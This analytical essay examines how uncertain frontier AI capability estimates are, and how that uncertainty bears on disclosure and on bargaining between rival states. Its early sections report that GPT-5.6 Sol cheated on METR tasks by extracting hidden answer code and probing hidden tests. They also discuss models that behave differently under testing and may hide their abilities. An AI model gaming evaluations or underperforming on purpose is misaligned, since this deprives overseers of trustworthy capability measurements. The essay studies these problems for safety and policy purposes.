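A strict scoring rule can hide an ability that a model has shown. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn that scores on the benchmark they introduce may greatly understate mathematical ability, because a model gets credit only for a proof in Lean. A model that finds the right argument but doesn't produce a Lean proof could therefore score zero. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied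 on.

A test is harder to score when the model cheats. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

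| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out such attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. For comparison, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

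METR's tasks also became too short. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation from much shorter tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This meant relying on the kind of forecast that testing a finished model is supposed to make unnecessary.

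### How tests can overstate ability

A score may be too high for several reasons, including cheating and contamination, which means that the model saw the answers during training. Epoch AI reduced the risk of contamination by choosing problems that nobody had solved, but as solutions are published, they will eventually enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI can then exclude the solved problems and compare models on the rest.

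Tests also tend to have clearer goals than real work. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with games that have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. According to eWeek, the AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar point about Astra's mathematical results, saying that mathematics has clear right and wrong answers and unlimited practice problems, unlike cancer research or military strategy.

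Announced successes can mislead for a different reason. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI developers announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Epoch AI's extra attempts show why this matters, since someone who heard only that Astra had solved five important open problems wouldn't know that it had failed on most of the list.

A test score sets a lower bound on a model's ability only at the task tested, and only if the model didn't cheat. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that it can solve unfamiliar puzzle games, but much weaker evidence about whether it could run a company or attack a power station.

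### What "cannot rule out" means

These problems make it easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it doesn't. One genuine demonstration can prove that the ability exists, but to rule it out, a developer needs confidence that its tests would have found it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model has crossed a danger threshold. Its tests would reveal this 70% of the time if it were true, and they never give a false alarm. If the model fails the tests, the chance that it has crossed the threshold falls to about 17%:

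0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 0.17

If the tests would reveal the ability 95% of the time when a model has it, the chance that a model that fails them still has the ability falls to about 3%. The model's answers could be identical to those it would give on less reliable tests, and the estimate would still differ because it depends on how much the developer trusts its own elicitation.

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could give that much help. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy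 tasks, which stand in for parts of making a weapon. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic activated the protections for Opus 4 because it "could not rule out the need" for them. It kept testing and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It did rule out the next level, ASL-4, so its uncertainty was specific to the lower threshold. Anthropic also wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. That makes sense because a small elicitation gap can change the answer there, while a model far below the threshold would stay below it even if the tests had missed a lot.

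OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra's hacking ability. The highest risk level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, so OpenAI couldn't wait until launch to decide.

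On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Internal tests over the previous few days had shown a large improvement. OpenAI introduced stricter security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical.

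OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

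Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file, Astra broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These results are more convincing than the perfect score on ExploitBench, because Astra couldn't have memorised attacks on flaws that nobody knew about.

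OpenAI says it changed its view because of more evidence and further tests. It also continued some smaller-scale development during August, so Astra itself may have improved a little. But OpenAI says that on 7 August it had the model and all its test results and still couldn't tell whether Astra was above or below the threshold.

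## How much the developer knows that outsiders do not

OpenAI was unsure about Astra on 7 August, but it knew much more about the model than almost anyone else. It had the training records and test scores, and it could run new tests whenever it wanted. Most outsiders had only OpenAI's announcements. Access to OpenAI's files would have removed some of their uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that OpenAI shared.

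A government that wants another country's developers to disclose what they know needs some idea of how much it would learn.

### Splitting an outsider's uncertainty

The formula that separated private from shared uncertainty also works for one outsider and one developer. Let D be all the evidence the developer has about the model's true ability, C:

Var(C) = Var(E[C | D]) + E[Var(C | D)]

As before, disclosure can remove only the first term.

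Suppose C is a score on a 100-point scale, and the outsider's estimate of it has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 100. The developer has a test result equal to C plus an error with a standard deviation of s points. Assume that both the ability and the error follow normal distributions, that the test is unbiased (its errors average zero), and that the size of the error has nothing to do with C. The share of the outsider's variance that disclosure removes is then:

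10² / (10² + s²)

| Error of the developer's tests | Share of variance removed | Outsider's standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80% | 4.5 points |
| 10 points | 50% | 7.1 points |
| 20 points | 20% | 8.9 points |

Suppose the outsider's best guess for the model's capability is 50 and the danger threshold is 60. The outsider thinks there is a 16% chance that the model is above the threshold. The developer then reveals a test score of exactly 50. If the test's error is 5 points, the chance falls to about 1%. If the error is 20 points, it falls only to 13%, even though the developer has been completely open.

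These assumptions are generous about the accuracy of the developer's tests. Honest tests tend to produce scores that are too low because testers rarely find the best way to use a model. If the shortfall were constant, everyone could add it back, but if it varies unpredictably from model to model, the variation increases s.

Repeating a test reduces only the error that varies independently between runs. If the developer runs a test with a 20-point error 16 times, and all of the error is independent, the average has an error of 5 points. Disclosure would then remove 80% of the variance instead of 20%. But suppose a weakness in the test software contributes 15 points of the error to every run. The other source then contributes about 13 points, because independent errors combine by their squares. Even unlimited runs would leave an error of 15 points, and disclosure would remove only 31% of the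 variance.

The test's error, s, is the hardest number to find, because we can measure it directly only if we know the model's true ability. The best available clue is how much someone later manages to raise the model's score.

### What only the developer can see

A developer's clearest advantage is being able to use a model before anyone else. In November 2025, Google announced Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends longer on hard problems. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race with Gemini 3* reported its score of 45.1% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* explained that safety testers would get access before paying subscribers did, so most people could read the score without being able to try Deep Think.

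Developers sometimes let outsiders check a model before releasing it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a note from ARC Prize about a preview of an unreleased model, which ARC Prize had verified a year earlier. But the developer chooses who gets access and when.

Developers also have private tests and records of how people use their products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the average score on an internal set of spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers rose from 59.1% with the previous model to 68.4% with the new one. It also reports that answers with errors were 30% less common when the new model ran on real ChatGPT queries with identifying details removed.

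That 30% applies to answers written with the help of web search. OpenAI's detailed results show that the share of answers without errors rose from 91.2% to 93.9% with search, but only from 87.3% to 88.0% without it. The share with errors therefore fell by about 31% with search and about 6% without. Outsiders can work this out only because OpenAI published both sets of figures, and they can't rerun the test without the queries. OpenAI isn't certain of the figures either, because it used other AI models to find the errors and warns that those models may make mistakes.

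Developers can use training records to answer questions that outsiders can only guess at. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning the benchmark or its colours. In its reasoning, the model correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of material about its puzzles, but couldn't tell whether Google had included it on purpose, which Google could presumably check in its records.

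They wouldn't necessarily show how much the material had raised the model's score, though. A developer can know almost everything about how it trained a model but much less about what the model can do. OpenAI, for example, had Astra's training data and still needed a new test to replace ExploitBench.

### A lead that rivals can't see yet

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study what happens when firms can hide their progress until they release a product. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

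The firms could agree to advance at speed g, so that neither ever goes above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. The difficulty is that each firm always knows its own capability but sees its rival's only after a deployment lag, L. A firm that secretly switches to full speed can therefore build up a lead of:

(1 − g) × L

If g is one half and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months of work at full speed. Its rival can then start racing too, but can't undo the lead.

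Whether the firms keep to the slower pace depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low enough, a firm gains by racing even when its rival would notice almost immediately, so pacing fails at any lag. If the risk is high enough, pacing can hold at any lag, because a firm that races endangers its own profits too much. Between these extremes, pacing can hold only if the lag is no longer than some limit, L*.

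The limit on the lag is sensitive to the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of 0.09 units of time when the rate of disaster is 0.6 per unit, 0.27 when it is 0.75, and 0.61 when it is 0.9. These figures are based on the values for profits, patience and safety progress in one of their illustrations, and on the assumption that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. No lag is short enough at a rate of 0.5 or below, and any lag is short enough at 1 or above. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison between limits matters. Raising the rate by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, allows a lag about seven times as long.

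This result is theoretical, and Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate the risk or the lag for real companies. They also assume that each firm knows its own capability exactly and that both firms know where the safety threshold is, so in terms of the variance split, disclosure would remove 100% of a rival's uncertainty. They suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms could shorten or eliminate the lag. But an evaluator at OpenAI on 7 August could have reported only that OpenAI didn't know which side of the threshold Astra was on.

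Another simplification is that a model creates no profit or risk until its developer deploys it. But OpenAI's rules require safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development.

### What outsiders find after release

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it themselves, which shrinks the developer's advantage. In the example above, an outsider who runs a test with an independent error of 5 points cuts the variance from 100 to 20. If the developer then discloses the result of an equally good test, the remaining variance falls by only 44%. Outsiders may even discover abilities that the developer hasn't reported.

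ARC-AGI-2 is a good example. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. ARC Prize keeps 120 of the tasks off the internet and uses them to verify scores.

In late 2025, Poetiq wrote software that made Gemini 3 Pro produce an answer, then repeatedly check and improve it. ARC Prize verified that this raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $31. Google's own slower mode, Deep Think, had scored 45.1% at $77 per task, so an outside company had got a better score from Gemini 3 Pro for less than half the price.

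*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that did better still. Johan Land, an independent researcher, combined GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. His system makes up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle, treating it as text in some, as an image in others and as a programming problem in the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and choose the two final answers. ARC Prize announced the verified result on 3 February 2026.

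| System | Who built it | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | OpenAI | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Three models combined | Land | 72.9% | $38.99 |

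In his summary, Land attributes the 54.0% score to Gemini 3 Pro alone, but in his table he credits it to Poetiq. The comparison with the developers is otherwise fair. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) uses ARC Prize's verified results on the same private tasks, and OpenAI's 52.9% and 54.2% match the scores Land lists.

Land's system scored 72.9%, which is 18.7 points higher than the best model from any developer, but this doesn't mean that any one of its three models could have scored that high alone. GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts and did all the judging, but Land didn't test how well the system would work without the other two models. He also ran the full test only once, and each task cost about 20 times as much as it did with GPT-5.2 alone.

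However, 72.9% is probably too low for what these models can do together. OpenAI's privacy settings for the verified test stopped GPT-5.2 from running and correcting its code as it worked, which Land says reduced accuracy. On the public puzzles, at least one attempt was right for 86% of the test grids, but the system gave a correct final answer for only 77% because the judges did not always choose the correct attempt.

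Land's records also show that repeated attempts can share an error. On one puzzle, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer, eight gave a different wrong answer, and one was right. Someone who ran the models many times and took the most common answer would have confidently concluded that the models couldn't solve it.

We can't tell from these results exactly how much the developers knew. Developers have more information than the scores they publish, and OpenAI or Google may have privately built stronger systems without disclosing them. OpenAI's puzzlement at GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of real ignorance.

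It also matters whether outsiders could have predicted the improvement. Poetiq added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and reported that the same method brought Opus 4.5 to a similar score, which would be a gain of about 16 points. Land's system beat plain GPT-5.2 by 20 points. If good outside software always added about 20 points, anyone could use a developer's score to estimate the improved score to within a few points.

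But the adjustment doesn't carry over to other tests. On ARC-AGI-3, the better harness added between 36 and about 80 points to Astra's Standard scores, so adding 20 would have been far too little.

Outsiders can also lose their advantage when the next model comes out. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Google. That is higher than Land's verified score, and the model reached it without his elaborate system. Land expected this and wrote that new models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. Outsiders may therefore know things about a released model that its developer doesn't, but the developer knows more about its next model until that is released too.

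Disclosure would therefore help more with some questions than with others. A developer can say whether an unreleased model exists, what it scored and what was in its training data, and outsiders can learn nearly all of this from the developer's files. The files may contain much less about how well the model would do with the best possible software. For released models, someone like Land may even have the best evidence.

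### Abilities that a model may not show

The analysis so far assumes that the developer's test errors are unrelated to the model's true ability. That assumption fails if a model does worse in tests than in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

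In that case, the model's weights would determine an ability that nobody has evidence of. The developer has the weights but can't tell what the model will do by reading them. If it shared every test result with a rival, both would have the same misleading score. A model might conceivably have better information about its abilities than any human does, but it could also underperform without having an accurate estimate of them, and then neither the model nor any human would know what it can do.

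This kind of error is especially troublesome because repeating the test may not reduce it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a dangerous ability, and a test would miss the ability 20% of the time. If one test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%:

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

If the misses are independent, three tests that find nothing reduce the chance that the model has the ability to about 0.3%. But if the 20% miss rate comes from models that would hide the ability in every test, the chance stays at 8% however many times the developer repeats the test. In that case, the developer and an outside inspector might both wrongly think that three tests had nearly settled the question.

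Bengio and colleagues say that models may have undetected abilities, but they do not claim to have found any in a particular model. In the experiments described earlier, researchers had hidden the abilities on purpose.

If a model has an ability that appears only in ordinary use, someone may find it after release. A customer could notice it first, but the developer has the usage records of all its customers and may recognise a pattern that no single customer can see.

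## What shared uncertainty does to a bargain

Seeing a developer's files would resolve some of a rival's doubts about a new model but not others. The doubts that disclosure could resolve are much more dangerous in a bargain than the others, as a simple example shows.

Two governments, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 to each. A has a new AI system that might help it in a conflict. A's chance of winning is 0.7 if the system works well and 0.3 if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and each side cares only about its average payoff. B offers A a share of the prize, and A either accepts it or fights.

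### Three versions of the same dispute

If neither government knows whether the system works, the best estimate of A's chance of winning is 0.5. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. B offers exactly that, A accepts, and B keeps 0.6.

Now suppose A knows whether its system works and B doesn't. Fighting is worth 0.6 to A if the system works and 0.2 if it doesn't, and B thinks the two are equally likely. B can offer 0.6, which A will always accept, and keep 0.4. Or B can offer 0.2. If the system doesn't work, A accepts and B keeps 0.8. If it works, A fights, which leaves B with 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. B's average is 0.5, so B does better by offering 0.2, even though that offer leads to conflict half the time.

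If both governments know, B offers 0.6 when the system works and 0.2 when it doesn't, and A accepts either way.

| Who knows whether the system works | B's offer | Chance of conflict | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Only A | 0.2 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Conflict reduces the two sides' combined payoff by 0.2. If only A knows the truth, verification that showed it to B would prevent a conflict half the time and raise the combined payoff by 0.1 on average. If neither side knows the truth, no conflict occurs, so verification would not raise the payoff.

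B gets the entire saving. A's average payoff is 0.4 in every row because B makes the only offer and never gives A more than necessary. A therefore has no reason to accept inspectors unless B offers it something in return.

The amount of uncertainty makes no difference when the two sides share it. If A's chance of winning were either 0.1 or 0.9, both governments would know much less about how a conflict would go, but B would still offer 0.4 and A would still accept.

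*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* says that greater uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities seems to raise the risk of war. Satellites can reveal weapons and help analysts estimate the capacity of data centres, but it is much harder to tell from a distance what an adversary's AI can do. The essay adds that spies inside the rival's leading AI project could get a decent idea of its capabilities. This fits the version of the dispute in which A knows whether its system works. If A doesn't know either, a spy would have no useful information to steal, and B wouldn't need any to reach a deal.

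### How much better informed one side has to be

Most developers know something about their models but not everything, so a real dispute would fall somewhere between these versions. Suppose A has private evidence that gives the right answer 70% of the time. A puts its chance of winning at 0.58 if the evidence is favorable and at 0.42 if it is unfavorable.

B's choice then depends on a threshold that Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, derive for this type of bargain:

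k = (pH − pL) / (pH − pL + cA + cB)

Here pH and pL are A's chances of winning when it is strong and when it is weak, and cA and cB are the losses that conflict causes each side. B makes the generous offer only if it thinks the probability that A is strong is greater than k. When A knows for certain whether its system works, k is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%. B thinks the probability is 50%, so it risks making the low offer. When A's evidence is right only 70% of the time, k falls to 44%, so B makes the generous offer.

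| How often A's private evidence is right | A's estimate of its chance | B's offer | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.46 or 0.54 | 0.44 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.42 or 0.58 | 0.48 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.38 or 0.62 | 0.28 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.34 or 0.66 | 0.24 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.30 or 0.70 | 0.20 | 50% |

Below 75%, A's private information is too weak to justify risking war, so B concedes enough to secure peace. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds a similar pattern in a model of a government that divides resources with an opposing group of uncertain military power. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when the uncertainty is low, but is willing to risk war when it is high.

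If A's evidence is right 70% of the time, disclosing it would only move money from A to B. B could offer 0.48 after good evidence and 0.32 after bad, instead of 0.48 in every case, so A's average share would fall to 0.40. This gives A a reason to refuse inspection, but refusing wouldn't make conflict more likely. A developer whose tests reveal little about its own model may therefore be a less dangerous negotiating partner than one with excellent tests that it keeps private.

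### When both sides dislike risk

So far, A and B have cared only about averages. If they dislike risk, they have more reason to settle. Suppose each side values a share x of the prize at √x, so that half the prize is worth about 71% as much as all of it. Winning a conflict is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and conflict takes 0.1 off either value. A accepts any x for which √x is at least p − 0.1, and B's limit is found the same way. The bargaining range, which Fearon defined as the set of deals both sides prefer to fighting, becomes much wider than the earlier 0.2.

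| What the two sides know | Least A will accept | Most B will give | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance is 0.3 or 0.7, but not which | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| A's chance is 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| A's chance is 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The bargaining range is widest when neither side knows, because a conflict with even odds is the riskiest kind. Uncertainty about the odds doesn't itself widen the range, which would also be 0.68 if both sides knew that A's chance was 0.5.

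Finding out the truth early can therefore leave people worse off. If B bargains before anyone knows whether A's system works, it offers A 0.16 of the prize and keeps 0.84. If both sides find out first, B keeps either 0.96 or 0.64. That averages 0.80, and B also risks getting the smaller amount. B would be equally happy with a guaranteed share of about 0.79, so finding out first leaves it worse off by the equivalent of 5% of the prize. A does no better, because its average payoff in the units used here is 0.4 either way.

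Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. The usual example is insurance. Homeowners can share the cost of fires as long as nobody knows whose house will burn. If everyone learned this in advance, the owners of the safe houses would drop out and the others would bear the whole loss. So before anyone knows, all of them would prefer that nobody find out. Similarly, two governments that don't know which of them will benefit more from AI can insure each other by agreeing to share the gains, although the one that benefits more may want to leave the deal once the facts emerge.

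The example leaves out the main benefit of information, which is helping people make better decisions. If A's system might cause a disaster, learning this early could be worth far more than any insurance it destroyed.

Dislike of risk also helps prevent conflict when only A knows whether its system works. With the square-root values, B gets 0.8 from the safe offer and an average of 0.59 from the gamble, so it makes the safe offer and there is no conflict. *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war* (Tarar 2022) finds more generally that when a side doesn't know whether its offer will succeed, even a small increase in either side's willingness to take risks makes war more likely. This holds even if both sides dislike risk overall. Tarar also shows that uncertainty about the opponent's attitude to risk can cause war through the same sort of gamble. Two governments could be equally ignorant about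 AI and still have private information about how much risk they would tolerate.

### Evidence from past conflicts

If leaders dislike risk, disputes with uncertain outcomes should lead to fewer wars. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub, 2016) tested this on historical data, focusing on uncertainty that comes from chance events in the fighting. Some scholars expected this uncertainty to cause more miscalculation, while others expected more caution.

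Bas and Schub had no direct measurements of leaders' beliefs, so they built a measure from the distribution of power among states. As Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) explains, a state much stronger than the rest can be fairly sure of winning whoever joins in, but when several states are about equally strong, any of them could enter the war and change the result. One version of the measure covered all states relevant to a possible conflict and gave more weight to powerful ones. Another focused on the region of the state that started the conflict, along with the major powers and any neighbours of the two sides.

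They then compared these measures with records of militarized disputes between states, taking account of distance, alliances, rivalries, types of government and shared borders. When system-wide uncertainty rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the probability of conflict fell from 15.6% to 9.7%. In a separate analysis of yearly totals, the expected number of new conflicts fell from about 11 to less than one. Regional uncertainty reduced the yearly number to around a quarter, but its effect on the probability of conflict wasn't statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

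The first effect is a fall of 38% and the second is a fall of more than 90%, which is too wide a range for anyone to rely on a particular figure. The direction is more consistent, and it fits the model with risk aversion. A model in which states care only about averages would predict no effect from shared uncertainty.

The results may not carry over to AI. In a world with several equal powers, rivals know roughly how strong everyone is but can't predict who will join a war, so they can see that the outcome is uncertain. With AI, the uncertainty is about how strong one side is. Balanced power might also affect the number of wars in ways unrelated to uncertainty.

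Caution also depends on leaders noticing how little they know. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub studied more than 850 texts by individual speakers from declassified documents on 44 Cold War crises that involved the United States. He found that certainty about an opponent's military made peace more likely when information justified that certainty. But leaders and advisers often overstated the precision of what they knew, and in those cases greater certainty could raise the risk of war. The error was most common when leaders had no combat experience, or when the people who made the estimates excluded the officials in charge of diplomacy.

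This second condition could easily apply to AI. If a laboratory or intelligence agency reports one benchmark score to a head of government, and nobody in the room understands the test's limits, the score will seem more precise than it is.

### Different readings of the same evidence

When neither side knows whether A's system works, the peaceful result depends on both sides giving it a chance of about 50%. Suppose they have seen the same evidence, but A thinks the system has an 80% chance of working and B thinks it has a 20% chance. A estimates its chance of winning at 0.62 and won't accept a share below 0.52. B estimates A's chance at 0.38 and won't give A a share above 0.48, so they can't make a deal.

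With these costs, the bargaining range disappears only when the two sides' estimates of the chance that the system works differ by more than 50 percentage points.

People can look at the same record of AI progress and forecast different things. Epoch AI's capability index now rises by about 14 points a year, up from about 8 before April 2024. One analyst might expect the faster pace to continue. Another might attribute it to a one-time gain from reasoning models and expect a return to the old pace. Over two years, their forecasts would differ by 12 points, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. They already have the same data, so they can't settle the disagreement by sharing it. Expert opinion doesn't settle it either, since the *International AI Safety Report* treats both outcomes as plausible.

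A disagreement about the pace of AI progress is harmful only if each side reads the evidence in its own favour. Suppose A has more computing power and would gain from fast progress, while slow progress would give B time to catch up. If A expects fast progress and B expects slow progress, each expects its position to improve, so the bargaining range shrinks. If their expectations are reversed, each expects its position to weaken, and the range grows.

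In bargaining theory, a prior is the belief someone holds before seeing any evidence. Most models follow Harsanyi and give both sides the same prior. In *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, Smith and Stam (2006) defend their earlier model, which drops this assumption. In the model, two nations start with different beliefs about which of them would win a war fought to the finish, and these beliefs are one cause of war.

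The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected to this approach in *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005). In their view, education, culture and experience are all kinds of information, and if two countries' starting beliefs don't come from any of these, it is hard to say where they do come from. They therefore see an explanation that relies on different starting beliefs as little better than claiming that nations fight because they like to.

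Fey and Ramsay also argue that the usual assumption allows for more disagreement than Smith and Stam had supposed. In one of their examples, two countries watch a new weapon in someone else's war. There are six equally likely states of the world, and country A would beat country B in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. A knows only that the state is 2 or 6, so it puts its chance of winning at one half. B knows only that the state is 2, 5 or 6, so it puts A's chance at one third. Both then learn that the state isn't 6. A is now certain it would win, while B puts A's chance at one half, so learning the same fact has widened the gap between their estimates from one sixth to one half.

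But these two countries have private information. If they had pooled what they knew, they would both have put A's chance at one half before the news and at 1 after it. Smith and Stam's countries could pool everything and still disagree. Negotiators could in principle tell the two situations apart, since a disagreement that remains after full disclosure must come from something other than hidden facts, but in practice they could never be sure that the other side had disclosed everything.

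Smith and Stam replied that their approach is useful for studying how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements during a war. Both sides have a point when it comes to AI. Fey and Ramsay are right that a government should look for hidden evidence before it decides that a rival simply thinks differently. But there is no long record of past transitions to advanced AI that would make everyone's starting beliefs converge, so some disagreements may well remain even after all the evidence is shared.

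### The dispute over mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational leaders shouldn't go on disagreeing once each sees that the other is ready to fight, even if they hold different private evidence. They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1, the lower number loses 1, and each player pays a small fee.

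Alice might think she should play with a 4, since it beats three of the six numbers Bob could roll and loses to only two. But Bob will reason the same way and play only with a 4 or higher, so if he agrees to play, the best Alice can do with a 4 is tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too, which makes a 5 a losing bet. If they both play only with a 6, they always tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither of them ever plays.

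Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this for war. They assume that both sides start with the same prior, that war happens only if both choose to fight, and that either can choose a settlement instead. Under these conditions, mutual optimism can't cause war. The result still holds for leaders who ignore unpleasant information in certain ways. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that it may fail if the two sides have different priors.

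Slantchev and Tarar reject the assumption that one side can secure peace by choosing a settlement, because peace needs both sides to agree and the other side might expect to get more from war. In their own model, B is optimistic if it thinks A is probably weak, and A is optimistic if it knows that it is strong. War happens if and only if both are optimistic. In the example, both are optimistic when only A knows whether its system works and the system does work.

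Fey and Ramsay's objection to models like this is that B would change its mind. Once A has rejected 0.2, B knows that A's system works. B would rather offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 than fight for an average of 0.2, so it would make a better offer if the two governments could still talk.

A's refusal proves its strength only because it leads to war. If A expected a better offer after refusing, it would refuse an offer of 0.2 even when its system didn't work, and B would learn nothing. Slantchev and Tarar also analyse a game in which B can always prevent war by continuing to talk. That game never ends in war, but B never makes a concession, and A is stuck with terms that are worse for it than fighting. They add that when A could have more than two levels of strength, B may remain optimistic even after a refusal. If A's chance of winning could be 25%, 50% or 75%, B might respond to a rejected offer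 with one that only the strongest A would reject.

Fey and Ramsay chose their assumptions to isolate the effect of optimism from other causes of war, and they don't claim that the assumptions hold in every crisis. A race to build AI looks more like Slantchev and Tarar's case, because a country can't make its rival stop by stopping its own work.

Both models predict peace if A and B start from the same beliefs and have the same evidence. Their predictions differ when at least one side has private information.

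### Suspicion that the other side knows more

Shared ignorance keeps the peace only if each side also believes that the other is ignorant. Philosophers call a fact mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. If a student says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

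In *What the Enemy Knows*, Chadefaux (2018) connects this distinction to the question of whether war can be rational. In an appendix, he describes a two-round game in which one player could be any of infinitely many types, and shows that it has no peaceful equilibrium of the standard kind. He also considers what changes when the game repeats forever or the players can communicate.

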